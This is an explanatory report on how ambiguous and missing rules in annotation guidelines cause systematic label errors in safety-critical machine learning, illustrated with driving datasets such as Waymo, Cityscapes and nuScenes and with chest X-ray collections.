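# Ambiguous and missing rules in annotation guidelines for safety-critical machine learning

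## What annotation guidelines do and how they fail

In supervised machine learning, a program learns from examples that people have already labelled. A model that finds pedestrians in camera images, for instance, learns from thousands of images on which people have drawn a box around each pedestrian. An annotation guideline is the document that sets out what those people should label and how. Developers also call it labelling instructions or annotation requirements, and researchers who work with text call it a codebook. The model learns what its developers meant by "pedestrian" only from the labels, so a vague or incomplete guideline can cause it to learn the wrong definition.

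### From raw data to reference labels

Annotation starts with raw data, such as camera images, laser scans or X-rays. Someone on the development side then writes a guideline that lists the classes (pedestrian, cyclist, car), the attributes to record for each object and how to treat difficult cases, such as a pedestrian's reflection in a shop window. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) adds the expected accuracy, the tools, the file format and any legal limits to that list.

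Annotators apply the guideline to the data, and reviewers check some or all of the labels and correct any errors. The results are reference labels, which everyone afterwards treats as correct. They are usually called "ground truth", but the term slightly overstates their authority, because each one records a decision that people made under a rule.

Developers divide the labelled data into a training set and a test set. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters until its output matches the reference labels of the training set. Developers then compare the model's output with the reference labels of the test set, which was kept out of training, to estimate how well the model works on data it has not seen. The same guideline usually governs the labels in both sets. If it contains a mistake, the model learns the mistake from the training set and is scored as correct for repeating it on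 the test set.

### A rider behind a van

A street image might show a person standing on an electric scooter behind the front of a parked van, which hides the legs and most of the scooter but leaves the head, trunk and handlebar visible. An annotator must make several decisions about this image before drawing anything. When Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 specialists in automated driving for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, one of them recalled uncertainty over such a decision, namely whether a person on a scooter counted as a relevant pedestrian.

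Public driving datasets differ on who counts as a pedestrian. Waymo, a self-driving car company, has its annotators label people on kick scooters, including electric ones, as pedestrians, according to the official rules that *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) reproduces. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) reserves "person" for people who would mainly rely on their legs to move, and labels anyone who relies on a device, from a scooter to a wheelchair, as a "rider". *nuScenes* (2020) has a separate "personal mobility" class, which its organisers leave out of their detection and tracking contests. Each choice is defensible, but a team that pools such datasets without reconciling the classes trains its model to treat a person on a scooter as a pedestrian in some images and as something else in others.

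Under Waymo's rules, one label covers both a scooter and its rider, while Cityscapes annotators label the rider and the vehicle separately. The Cityscapes rules group scooters with motorcycles and mopeds, and that wording leaves some doubt about whether the group includes stand-up electric scooters.

When a rider's legs are hidden, one annotator may box only what is visible, and another may estimate where the feet are and box the whole body. An instruction to mark only visible parts does not fully settle the matter, because annotators interpret even that differently, as an interviewee warned in a companion study, *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025). The right choice depends on what the label is for. Software that predicts the rider's path needs the position of the feet. A verification specialist in the interviews also warned against boxes that are too small, because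 underestimating an object's size causes problems for collision avoidance.

The class also matters because of how fast scooter riders can move. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) point out in *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments* that scooter riders look much like pedestrians but can reach 45 kilometres per hour (12.5 metres per second). The average moving pedestrian in nuScenes moves at 1.3 metres per second. Gilroy and colleagues warn that a car that confuses the two may brake hard or swerve unnecessarily.

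### Four sources of inconsistent labels

When two competent people label the rider differently, the cause may be the wording of a rule, a missing rule, a lapse of attention or the image itself. Distinguishing these causes matters because a remedy for one often has no effect on another.

A rule is ambiguous when competent annotators can reasonably read it in more than one way. One of the driving specialists described a project whose guideline asked for "relevant" pedestrians without strictly defining relevance, and the annotators' interpretations diverged. The label "infiltration" is a well-known case in chest radiology. Most specialists in chest imaging discourage the term, according to *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs* (2020), because it may mean fluid in the lung to one reader, scarring to another, and a partial collapse to a third. Writing a definition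 down does not always help, because a single white patch could fit several definitions. *VinDr-CXR* (2020), a dataset of chest X-rays that radiologists annotated, has three labels that could all apply to the same patch. It defines infiltration as an abnormal substance that builds up in the lung tissue and consolidation as a process that fills the air sacs with fluid, pus, blood or cells, and it adds "lung opacity" as a blanket tag.

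A domain rule is missing when the guideline does not state a decision that the application needs. Often the answer is so obvious to an expert that nobody thinks to write it down. One interviewee had worked with a list of classes drawn up in the United States that did not include trams. An annotator using such a list can label a tram as a bus or a train, or skip it, without breaking a rule.

The medical example is pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the difference matters a great deal to clinicians. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) showed that the pneumothorax label in a large public X-ray collection did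 not distinguish treated from untreated cases. (Those labels came from radiology reports, not from annotators with a guideline, but the omission is of the same kind.) *CheXpert* (2019), a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, also has no drain labels, and *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) still had to train a separate model to supply them.

A slip is an error by someone who knows the rule, such as an annotator who overlooks a pedestrian or clicks the wrong class. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) notes that radiologists miss findings that are obvious in retrospect because they are tired or the phone rings.

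The number of slips in driving data depends heavily on what one counts. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, re-annotated the pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used set of driving images, and found that at least 18% of the labels were missing or badly placed. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, extended the work to seven KITTI classes and counted 22,710 missing objects, equal to 57% of the original labels. The count fell to 961, or 2.4%, when they kept only objects that were at least 40 pixels high and whose class the annotators largely agreed on. Many of the others were tiny, and some lay in regions that KITTI's creators had marked "don't care". It would be unfair to call all of these slips, because some of the original annotators were following a convention.

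Finally, some data are too unclear for any rule to settle. If the scooter rider is a dozen dark pixels at the far end of the street, rewording the pedestrian rule will not make the image clearer. Penquitt and colleagues gave their annotators a "can't solve" button for such cases. They also collected at least 11 votes per object and stored the share of votes for each answer as a soft label, rather than recording only the winning answer. Pneumonia, fluid from a failing heart and bleeding into the air sacs often look alike on a chest X-ray. CheXpert still includes pneumonia as a label, although its creators acknowledge that pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis, and it allows the value "uncertain". A guideline can at least specify what to do when the data are too unclear. Waymo's annotators, for example, leave an object unlabelled if they cannot tell from the image whether it is a pedestrian. This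 helps, but annotators may then disagree about which objects are too unclear to label.

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) classifies the causes of inconsistent annotations differently, as insufficient information, insufficient expertise, human error and subjectivity. Its "insufficient information" covers both unclear guidelines and poor data. This report separates the two because rewriting the guidelines can fix only the first. Insufficient expertise overlaps with missing rules, since a novice has to guess where an expert can fill the gap from knowledge.

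Subjectivity is harder to classify. In their study, 11 intensive-care consultants graded how ill patients were, from A to E, in 60 cases described by six measurements each. Although the task was well understood, the grades differed. Clearer definitions of the grades might have led the consultants to agree, or six measurements might not be enough to determine a grade. Labels alone do not always show whether a rule is ambiguous or the data are insufficient.

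### Random and systematic error

Label errors can be random, with no pattern, or systematic, recurring for the same kind of case. Slips tend to be random because a tired annotator can make one on any image, although they are surely more common with small objects than with large ones. Ambiguous and missing rules tend to cause systematic errors because they affect every case that the rule covers or should cover. For example, an annotator who decides that scooter riders are pedestrians will probably label later scooter riders the same way.

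An invented example shows why the source of labeling errors matters more than their number. Suppose a dataset shows 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 ride scooters, and the application needs scooter riders as a separate class. Careless annotators who mislabel 2% of people at random make 2,000 errors, about 20 of them on scooter riders. Careful annotators whose guideline omits scooters, and who all choose "pedestrian" for the riders, make only half as many errors. But they mislabel every scooter rider, so the model has no correct example of that class to learn from.

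Annotators can also agree completely and still be wrong. Suppose three people label each object, each mislabels one object in ten, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three have misread the rule in the same way, the vote is unanimous and wrong every time. Saeeda and colleagues distinguish two aspects of data quality: accuracy, which is whether a label is correct, and consistency, which is whether different annotators would give the same label. Agreement scores such as kappa and alpha, which correct for chance, measure only consistency.

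A labelling tool that proposes classes can raise agreement without raising accuracy. Penquitt and colleagues showed some annotators a proposed class for each object and compared their answers with those of annotators who saw no proposal. Annotators leaned towards accepting the proposal for everyday objects in Pascal VOC and kitchen items in COCO, both general image datasets, but the effect was weak or absent in KITTI, a driving dataset.

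### Scoring boxes and detectors

Intersection over union (IoU), a score often used in work on labelled images, measures how well two boxes match. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a box around the scooter rider's whole body would be 60 pixels wide and 180 high, or 10,800 pixels, and a box around the part above the van would be 60 wide and 80 high, or 4,800 pixels. The small box lies inside the large one, so the IoU is 4,800 divided by 10,800, or 0.44. A common convention counts two boxes as a match only if their IoU is at least 0.5, so a detector that correctly estimates the whole body would fail against a reference label that covers only the visible part.

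Mean average precision (mAP) scores a detector across all classes. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct. To calculate the average precision for one class, evaluators rank the detections by the model's confidence, take the precision at each correct one, add up these values and divide by the number of reference objects. For example, if the reference labels contain two pedestrians and the detector returns three boxes, of which the first and third are correct, the precision is 1 at the first box and 2/3 at the third. The average precision is then (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. The mAP is the mean over all classes, so if cyclists are the only other class and score 0.57, it is 0.70. Benchmarks vary in the details, and "mAP50" means that a match requires an IoU of at least 0.5.

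Suppose the "wrong" box surrounds the scooter rider, whom the guideline does not count as a pedestrian. Under Waymo's rule, the rider would be a third reference pedestrian and all three boxes would be correct. The average precision for pedestrians would be 1 and the mAP 0.79, with no change to the detector.

### What makes an application safety-critical

An application is safety-critical when its errors can injure or kill people. A photo-sorting app is not safety-critical, because it can mislabel a scooter rider without hurting anyone. Two features of safety-critical applications make guidelines more important than usual.

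Rare cases account for much of the harm, while overall scores mostly reflect common ones. nuScenes contains 395 personal-mobility boxes and 208,240 boxes around adult pedestrians, according to a summary sheet, the *data card nuScenes*. The organisers merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which excluded personal mobility from the scoring. Even if they had merged it with adult pedestrians, a detector that missed all 395 would have missed only about 0.2% of the objects in the combined class.

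The pneumothorax case shows the same effect in a trained model. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. The area was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, and 0.77 for those without one, who were the patients in danger. Because 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated.

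The test labels are also part of the safety evidence. To show that its car recognises vulnerable road users, a manufacturer will cite results on a test set, and those results are only as reliable as the labels. If the guideline wrongly classes the scooter rider as a pedestrian, both the training labels and the test labels will contain the error. The detector will then report a pedestrian and be marked correct, and the car's planning software will plan for someone stepping out from behind the van at walking pace.

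## Where labelling rules go missing in a development project

Carmakers increasingly outsource the labelling of their images. A carmaker buys whole systems, such as a camera with its software, from a "Tier 1" supplier, which buys components and services, including annotation, from "Tier 2" companies. A labelling rule may therefore be passed on three times before an annotator applies it.

Saeeda and colleagues described this chain in two November 2025 papers. *RE for AI in Practice* covers annotation requirements, and *Data Annotation Quality Problems* covers annotation errors. Both report 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research institutes in Europe. They print the same table of participants, down to the years of experience, so they almost certainly draw on the same interviews and are not independent evidence. However, the requirements paper dates the interviews from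 September 2024 to February 2025, and the error paper dates them from October 2024 to April 2025. The table numbers only 19 people, and the total of 20 seems to double-count a quality expert who gave two interviews.

### From carmaker to annotator

The carmaker starts with a goal. An engineer interviewed for *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) said that customers usually send very abstract requirements, such as to "never miss a single pedestrian, ever", which the engineer then had to break down into something feasible for each component. The paper's interviews, with 19 people from five companies in the Swedish car industry, took place about three years before those for the other two papers. They are a separate source, although Eric Knauss is an author of all three papers.

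In an example that Peng and colleagues constructed, a carmaker wants the software to find every road user within 50 metres. A goal like this does not define a pedestrian, and the carmaker may see no need to define one, because a scooter rider labelled "pedestrian" still counts as found. Only the supplier's engineers need a separate class for scooter riders, because they have to predict where the riders will go. If the engineers don't add a rule for this class, probably nobody will.

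Purchasing makes missing labelling rules harder to fix. One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees said that buyers and suppliers in machine learning need to keep adjusting the specification without reopening the commercial negotiation each time. The interviewee therefore thought it unworkable to take a blueprint to five vendors and pick the cheapest, as sourcing managers would prefer. The interviewee's company had instead chosen suppliers it could talk to.

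Suppliers can also miss a rule when they reuse someone else's class list. The American class list without trams came up in an interview with a supplier's head of research. Whoever drew up the list may have had no trams to label, and the next user can't tell from a list of classes which streets it was written for.

The supplier next hands its rules to an annotation company, which may rewrite them. A perception expert at one such company told Saeeda and colleagues that clients often provide guidelines and that the company frequently revises them for efficiency. Annotators, the expert added, should not have to read 140 pages. Simplifying a guideline of that length may well help, but an editor who doesn't know how the supplier will use the labels can easily cut a sentence that mattered. (The figure of 140 pages is weak evidence of typical length. It is one person's remark in the error paper,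 while in the requirements paper Saeeda and colleagues write that guidelines "often" exceed 140 pages and cite a work from 2020.)

Other rules reach annotators intact but are too vague to apply. For example, an engineer working on emergency braking might take a "relevant" pedestrian to mean anyone who could step into the car's path, but an annotator looking at a single image has to guess how far from the kerb a person can be and still count. Doubt also came up in the interviews over whether a construction worker is a pedestrian, since the worker is on foot but may stand in the traffic lane for hours and direct cars with hand signals. Either answer is workable as long as everyone uses the same one.

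Saeeda and colleagues call the loss of labelling rules between organisations "misaligned hand-offs". Their main source, a senior researcher at a university, said that carmakers may not share requirements directly with suppliers, and that the instructions are incomplete or altered by the time they reach annotators. The same researcher told the stories of the "relevant" pedestrian and the scooter rider. They attribute related complaints to five other interviewees, including two at a supplier and two at a carmaker, so the account does not depend on one outsider, although its most vivid details come from the researcher.

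The purpose of the label tends to get lost at the last hand-over, from the annotation company to the annotator. A machine-learning expert at a supplier reported that annotators often say they could do better if they knew what the data would be used to train. The claim is second-hand, since nobody in the participant table has the job title of annotator, but it is plausible. An annotator who knows that the labels will train a path predictor has a reason to estimate where a hidden pedestrian's feet are, even if the guideline doesn't say to.

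The problem gets worse with more annotators. One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees had seen the same type of object given different classes in different images because "hundreds of annotation people" had interpreted the specification differently. The interviewee considered this a bigger problem than boxes that were a few pixels off. Participants in a later workshop also voted consistency the most pressing annotation problem, although it received only about five of the 31 votes (16%).

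Annotators' questions could expose these gaps, but they often do not reach the people who write the guidelines. A quality expert at an annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues that the most striking omission from the process was a feedback loop, without which teams could not adjust their approach during annotation and repeated their mistakes. The expert also said that a supervisor may change a label because they interpret the rule differently. If the supervisor changes the label but not the guideline, the next annotator will face the same gap.

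Keeping the work in-house removes some hand-overs, but according to a machine-learning expert at a carmaker, internal teams tend to explain the details in meetings and then forget them.

### Five challenges and 18 types of error

In the requirements paper, Saeeda and colleagues group the difficulties into five challenges: gaps in edge-case coverage, ambiguous requirements, changing requirements, inconsistent requirements, and limited resources. Edge cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews and ambiguity in 15. These complaints were common among the people the researchers asked about annotation requirements, but the counts do not measure how often a guideline fails.

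Changing requirements can make a labelling rule incomplete even if nobody edits it. Saeeda and Abraham (2026) held 16 interviews between March and June 2025 for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*. They describe how engineers add capabilities, such as predicting where an object will go, faster than anyone updates the written requirements. They mention labelling only in passing, but new capabilities can also leave gaps in labelling guidelines. For example, a class that combines walkers and scooter riders may be adequate for software that only has to detect people, but once the software predicts their paths, the same guideline lacks a domain rule.

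The error paper groups 18 types of error under three dimensions of data quality. One of these, completeness, is whether all the required data and labels are present.

| Dimension | Error types in Saeeda and colleagues' taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Completeness | omitted attributes; missing feedback loop; privacy and compliance omissions; omitted edge cases; selection bias; poorly synchronised or calibrated sensors |
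| Accuracy | wrong class label; bounding-box errors; granularity mismatch (too much or too little detail); insufficient guidance; bias-driven errors |
| Consistency | disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; lack of purpose knowledge (annotators do not know what the labels are for); misaligned hand-offs; too little checking and record-keeping; no shared standards across companies; labels that do not line up between sensors, such as camera and laser scanner |

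Many of these are causes of bad labels rather than bad labels themselves. "Insufficient guidance" means guidelines too vague or incomplete to work from, such as a guideline that initially left annotators unsure what to do in poor visibility. "Ambiguous instructions" means guidelines so unclear, complex or contradictory that annotators read them differently. Saeeda and colleagues put insufficient guidance under accuracy because it leads to wrong labels, and ambiguous instructions under consistency because they lead to conflicting ones. A single vague sentence can cause both problems. For example, inconsistent labels for construction workers could count as an omitted edge case, insufficient guidance, ambiguous instructions and disagreement between annotators at once.

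Insufficient guidance was the most common complaint under accuracy, and ambiguous instructions were the most common under consistency. Because these complaints overlap, they are closer to a single finding that practitioners often complain about guidelines.

The researchers began with 64 codes, or labels for recurring points in the transcripts, and removed those with three mentions or fewer. This is a reasonable way to find common problems but a questionable way to find serious ones in a safety-critical application, because only one participant might know about a dangerous fault. The researchers discuss some of the discarded codes separately, including the slow drift in labels as guidelines change.

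Four experts then reviewed the taxonomy favourably through a questionnaire: one from a carmaker, one from a Tier 1 supplier and two from Tier 2 companies. One compared it to safety engineers' catalogues of failure modes, and another called it a checklist for setting up annotation work. They also suggested merging some overlapping categories. Their reviews are decent evidence that practitioners find the list useful, but they cannot establish that it is complete or that the causes are right. The programme of an AI engineering conference held in April 2026 lists the work as a full paper, under a title beginning *Data Annotation Errors in AI-Enabled Perception* (2026), and the abstract describes the same interviews.

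Peng and colleagues judged which of their own proposed remedies would address each of the 44 root causes of these errors. A document in which the parties agree on goals and responsibilities before labelling starts would address 29 of them, and a template for individual rules would address 18. They infer that many errors begin with poor agreement about the task before labelling starts. They made these judgements on paper, without trying the remedies, and any flaws in the list of causes also affect the results.

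### Can a guideline be both short and complete?

Practitioners disagree about what makes a good guideline. The perception expert who objected to 140 pages wanted simpler rules, and argued that complexity increases inaccuracies even when the data are perfect. A data scientist at a supplier told Saeeda and colleagues that a guideline cannot be very concise and also cover all the details. Both seem right if every annotator must read and remember the whole document. The conflict is less severe if annotators can find a rule when they need it, which depends partly on how the rules are written and presented.

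A quality expert at a Tier 2 company went further, saying that unambiguous annotation requirements are impossible because "images are inherently ambiguous". That is true of figures too distant to make out, but the construction worker may be standing in full daylight ten metres from the camera. The annotator can see exactly what the person is doing and still not know which class to choose, because someone else has yet to make that decision. The missing tram class is also unrelated to image quality.

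The quality expert also described testing guidelines with annotators and refining them to improve clarity, which would be pointless if clarity were unattainable. The expert's remark is perhaps best read as a warning against trying to remove every ambiguity in advance.

The expert's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the more one tries to pin down edge cases, the more exceptions turn up. In most projects a team could reasonably stop once the remaining exceptions were rare enough, but in driving the rare cases may be the ones that injure people. A verification specialist at a carmaker added that nobody can write explicit rules for scenarios nobody has foreseen. A team can still ask annotators to flag anything the guideline does not cover. Saeeda and colleagues list the lack of a way to do this as one cause of omitted edge cases.

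All of this is opinion from experienced people. Neither paper reports a trial of a short guideline against a long one.

### Cost, deadlines and staff turnover

Low pay increases the need for complete guidelines. The data scientist told Saeeda and colleagues that annotation pays too little to attract domain experts. General-purpose workers do it instead, and they need the rules in writing. But tight budgets also reduce the time available for writing them. One team skipped early planning to save money and later found that it had covered edge cases poorly.

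Budget cuts also make missing rules harder to detect. The quality expert at the annotation company reported that manual checks had fallen from 10% of the work to 5%. Suppose a batch contains 20 construction workers, all labelled under the same misreading, and reviewers check objects at random. The chance that they see none of the 20 is about 12% (0.9²⁰) with a 10% check and about 36% (0.95²⁰) with a 5% check.

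Deadlines discourage annotators from consulting the rules they have. Heyn and colleagues give the example of a 20-second limit per image, which is too little time to search a 140-page document. Some of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees said that annotators skip edge cases to meet their quotas.

High turnover means constant retraining and, according to the interviewees, less consistent labels. Turnover is especially damaging where rules exist only in conversation, because people who leave take their knowledge of past decisions with them. Some teams could annotate only 20% of the data they had collected, but hiring more annotators also introduced inconsistencies.

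The interviewees were sure that these savings led to larger losses later. The data scientist said that fixing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly from the start. A research engineer with a year or two of experience said that saving days on annotation had led to months of debugging the model. The university researcher blamed missing 3D annotation features for errors in detecting the drivable area during tests. These claims may all be true, but neither paper contains project accounts or model scores to support them. In the error paper, Saeeda and colleagues call for quantitative studies of how specific errors affect models.

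### Shorter chains in medicine

Medical projects often have fewer hand-overs, because doctors or researchers do the labelling themselves. For *Zones of (un)certainty*, Luitse and Blanke (2026) interviewed 12 PhD candidates who annotate data at two Dutch university medical centres. Seven were AI researchers in medical imaging and five worked in intensive care. Such annotators probably know what the labels are for, while many annotators in the car industry apparently do not.

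Annotators have to settle cases that no rule decides. One annotator, marking calcium in heart scans, showed how its appearance changes from one 3-millimetre slice to the next. Luitse and Blanke found that annotators worked through uncertain cases with colleagues, experts and AI suggestions until each had a single label. The label alone does not record the doubt or the reasoning, so a later annotator may have to settle the same question again.

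Medical AI developers can also lack the knowledge to notice a bad rule. According to Luitse and Blanke's summary of *This ground truth is muddy anyway* (Högberg, 2025), a study based on interviews and observations, the reliability of labels varies between hospitals and groups of experts, and developers often lack the medical expertise to compare them. The problem is roughly reversed in driving, where developers have the knowledge that annotators need.

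Commercial pressure shapes labelling rules in medicine too. *Ground Truth Or Dare* (Zając and colleagues, 2023) examined the decisions that three health-technology organisations made before annotation began. *Position* (2026), a paper on how people construct reference labels, lists the influences that Zając and colleagues found: regulation, the context in which people create and use the system, commercial and operational demands, differences in knowledge, and the limits of the labelling process.

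Expert annotators are also hard to keep. For *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, researchers recruited 15 clinicians over two years to judge 300 samples of intensive-care notes. Ten quit because of the training required to access the data and the demands of the annotation itself. The researchers had intended the 300 samples as a pilot, the stage at which a team can find gaps in its rules without wasting much work, but after about 15 months of annotation the samples became the final dataset.

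## Writing rules that annotators apply alike

A guideline author who starts from a list of classes can easily copy someone else's omissions, as the list without trams showed. In a safety-critical application, it is better to start from the accident the system should prevent. The author then works out what the rest of the system will do with the model's output, lists the decisions annotators must make to produce suitable labels, and writes a rule for each decision.

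### From the hazard to the label

For example, the right minimum size, in pixels, for labelling a pedestrian depends on how fast the car travels. Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz, in *Domain-centric ADAS datasets*, calculated how far ahead a car must detect a stationary obstacle to stop in time. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems.) They assumed that the car brakes without delay and slows by 7 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is then the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or about 14 metres at 50 kilometres per hour, 55 metres at 100 and 93 metres at 130. At 130 kilometres per hour, a one-second delay before braking would add 36 metres.

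A camera's field of view and resolution determine how many pixels high a person appears at each of these distances. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the front camera on the nuScenes cars covers 70 degrees with an image 1,600 pixels wide. An adult 1.7 metres tall would be about 139 pixels high at 14 metres, 35 pixels at 55 metres and 21 pixels at 93 metres. If annotators skipped everyone less than 40 pixels high, they would leave out adults of that height more than about 49 metres away. That might be acceptable for a city shuttle, but not for a car on a country road.

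The same calculation can show that the data are inadequate before anyone labels them. Diviš and colleagues looked for labelled pedestrians beyond 93 metres in six public driving datasets. They found 55 in Lyft Level 5, six in nuScenes and none in the other four. No labelling rule could have helped in one of those four, Waymo's, because the company cut off the data from its main lidar (a laser scanner) at 75 metres, according to its dataset overview, *Perception*.

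### A test, a default and a way to ask

Annotators can apply a rule the same way only if it depends on something they can see. "Relevant pedestrian" fails because relevance is not visible in an image. "Anyone on the road, or on the pavement beside it with no wall or fence in between" is cruder, but two people looking at the same image will usually agree on whom it includes.

Under the Cityscapes definitions, annotators separate a "person" from a "rider" by imagining whether the human would walk or use a device to move one metre. This works for most people in a street, but annotators have to guess about someone who has stopped beside a bicycle. For that case, the definitions add that a human with both legs on the same side of the bicycle is a person, which annotators can check without guessing.

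Sometimes the image does not show what the test requires, such as when a van hides a rider's feet. The rule then needs a default, or each annotator will invent their own.

Finally, annotators need a way to report cases that the rule does not cover, and somebody has to be responsible for answering them. The answer should go into the guideline as well as back to the annotator who asked. It also helps if annotators can give a provisional label and carry on, since people with a quota are unlikely to stop for a query. A rule for the scooter rider behind the van might read:

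> Label a person as a scooter rider if at least one foot is on the scooter, even if the scooter is standing still. Label a person walking beside a scooter as a pedestrian, and box the scooter separately. If you cannot see the feet, tick "feet hidden" and choose "scooter rider" if a hand is on the handlebar or "pedestrian" if not. If none of this fits, choose the nearest class, tick "query" and carry on.

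### Classes, riders and attachments

Every object that annotators are likely to meet should fit exactly one class. Authors can check this by testing a list of awkward objects against every definition. The class table of the driving dataset *Mixed Signals* (2025) would fail this check. Its motorcycle class includes "motorized bikes", but its bicycle class also includes motorised bicycles. The motorcycle class covers "scooters" too, while electric scooters belong to a third class, for portable personal vehicles. A reader can guess that "scooters" means the sit-down kind, but two readers may put a bicycle with a motor in different classes.

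The check also exposes gaps. *Mixed Signals* defines pedestrians as people travelling on foot, and mentions walking and running. *MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026) defines a pedestrian as someone who is walking or sitting and not on a vehicle. Read literally, neither definition clearly covers a person standing at the kerb. Annotators surely label such people anyway, so the omission probably does little harm, but it shows how easily an author can leave out an obvious case.

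Otherwise, Rasch and Pai's rules are unusually thorough. They recorded their street images in Gothenburg while walking or riding a bicycle or an e-scooter. A rider and vehicle share one box, even when the rider is waiting at a traffic light or just getting on. Someone pushing a vehicle is labelled as two objects, a pedestrian and a vehicle. Child seats and backpacks go inside the box, while suitcases and buggies stay outside. Vehicles that have fallen over or lost a wheel still count.

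Three annotators independently labelled 258 of the images. Their agreement on class, measured by kappa, was 0.94 for e-scooter riders and 0.92 for cyclists, but only 0.73 for parked e-scooters and 0.76 for parked bicycles. Size does not fully explain the gap, because among small objects alone kappa was 0.88 for e-scooter riders and 0.67 for parked e-scooters. One possible cause is the rule that annotators label only the closest and most distinguishable vehicle in a dense bicycle rack, since two annotators may well pick different ones. Rasch and Pai did not test this explanation. They also had no comparison group working with simpler rules, so the high agreement on riders does not prove that the detailed rules worked.

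They also excluded mopeds and large cargo cycles, because these were too rare and would have unbalanced the dataset. That is reasonable for a research benchmark but would be a bad decision for a car, which will still encounter cargo cycles.

### Hidden parts, crowds and areas to ignore

Published annotation guidelines differ on how to draw a box around a partly hidden object, and on what to do where objects are too crowded or unclear to label one by one.

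| Rulebook | Partly hidden objects | Crowded or unclear areas |
|---|---|---|
| *nuScenes* | 3D box at the object's estimated full size | no separate labels for bicycles in a rack; scoring ignores racks |
| Waymo | camera box around the visible parts only, plus a separately drawn 3D box | "No Label Zones", such as the far side of a highway |
| Cityscapes | outline of the visible part | one group label where the boundaries between neighbours are unclear |
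| PASCAL VOC | box around the visible part, with flags for objects that are heavily hidden or cut off | a "difficult" flag; scoring skips flagged objects |

Planning software needs to know how much of the road a vehicle occupies, so nuScenes annotators estimate what they cannot see. Fong and colleagues report that at long range, where the lidar returns nothing, annotators take a vehicle's width from the camera and its distance from the radar, and fill in its length from the typical size of that type of vehicle. A detector that learns from camera images has only the visible pixels, which is a good argument for Waymo's tight boxes. Waymo draws both kinds of box, which is the most expensive option but avoids the choice, and links the two with an identifier when both sensors captured the object.

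Guidelines also need a rule for objects cut off by the edge of the image. The Purdue CAM2 Project's *CAM2 Image Labeling Guidelines*, copied largely from PASCAL VOC's 2007 rules, tell annotators to mark an object as "truncated" if more than "15-20%" of it lies outside the bounding box. Because this is a range instead of a single threshold, an annotator who estimates 17% can mark the object as truncated or not, and either answer complies.

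Areas to ignore are useful because leaving an object unlabelled affects both training and testing. If annotators skip a distant crowd and nobody marks the area, training treats the crowd as background, and the test counts every correct detection in it as a false alarm. An ignore mark removes the area from the calculation. Waymo flags each lidar point inside a No Label Zone, and developers who submit results must state which of their detections overlap one. However, a detector can miss everything in an ignored area without lowering its score. The guideline's author should therefore be able to explain why nothing there could endanger anyone. For the far side of a highway, the explanation would presumably be that a barrier separates it from the vehicle's side.

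### Glass, mirrors and posters

Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview* forbids holes in foreground objects, so whatever shows through a car's windows counts as car, and the sky between a tree's leaves counts as tree. Under the Purdue guidelines, annotators label objects they can see through glass. If a child stands behind a parked car with head and shoulders visible through its windows, an annotator following Cityscapes labels those pixels as car, while one following Purdue draws a box and labels it as a person.

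Each rule suits its format. Cityscapes assigns every pixel to one class, and tracing each shape seen through a window would take a long time, whereas boxes can overlap freely. But a system meant to stop for children who step out from between parked cars has few early warnings, and the Cityscapes rule removes one of them by labeling a child seen through a car's windows as part of the car.

Other rules in the Purdue guidelines are also unsuitable for driving. Annotators label objects in mirrors, and people in posters if the picture is photorealistic. This does no harm in a collection of general photographs, but in street images it would teach a car that the life-size model in a bus-stop advertisement is a pedestrian. The rule for glass is more sensible, because annotators treat a reflection, such as a pedestrian's in a shop window, as something that blocks the view.

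### What a three-pixel tolerance allows

Saeeda and colleagues attribute bounding-box errors partly to weak quality-control tolerances and partly to ambiguous rules for hidden objects. A number that looks reasonable can cause both problems, as simple arithmetic shows.

Researchers relabelled the vehicles in part of KITTI to see how detectors trained on the new labels would perform. They set a minimum size of 15 by 15 pixels and allowed an error of 3 pixels. The tolerance has at least two readings. If it applies to each dimension, a 15-by-15 vehicle may get an 18-by-18 box, which is 44% too large and has an IoU of 225/324, or 0.69, with the correct box. If it applies to each edge, the vehicle may get a 21-by-21 box, which is 96% too large and has an IoU of 225/441, or 0.51, barely above the usual threshold of 0.5 for a match.

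Errors in the other direction lower the IoU more. A box 3 pixels too small on every side measures 9 by 9 and has an IoU of 0.36 with the correct box. If one annotator draws the 21-by-21 box and another the 9-by-9 box, both have followed the rule, but the IoU between their boxes is only 0.18. The same tolerance hardly matters on a vehicle of 150 by 150 pixels, where a box of 156 by 156 still has an IoU of 0.92 with the correct box.

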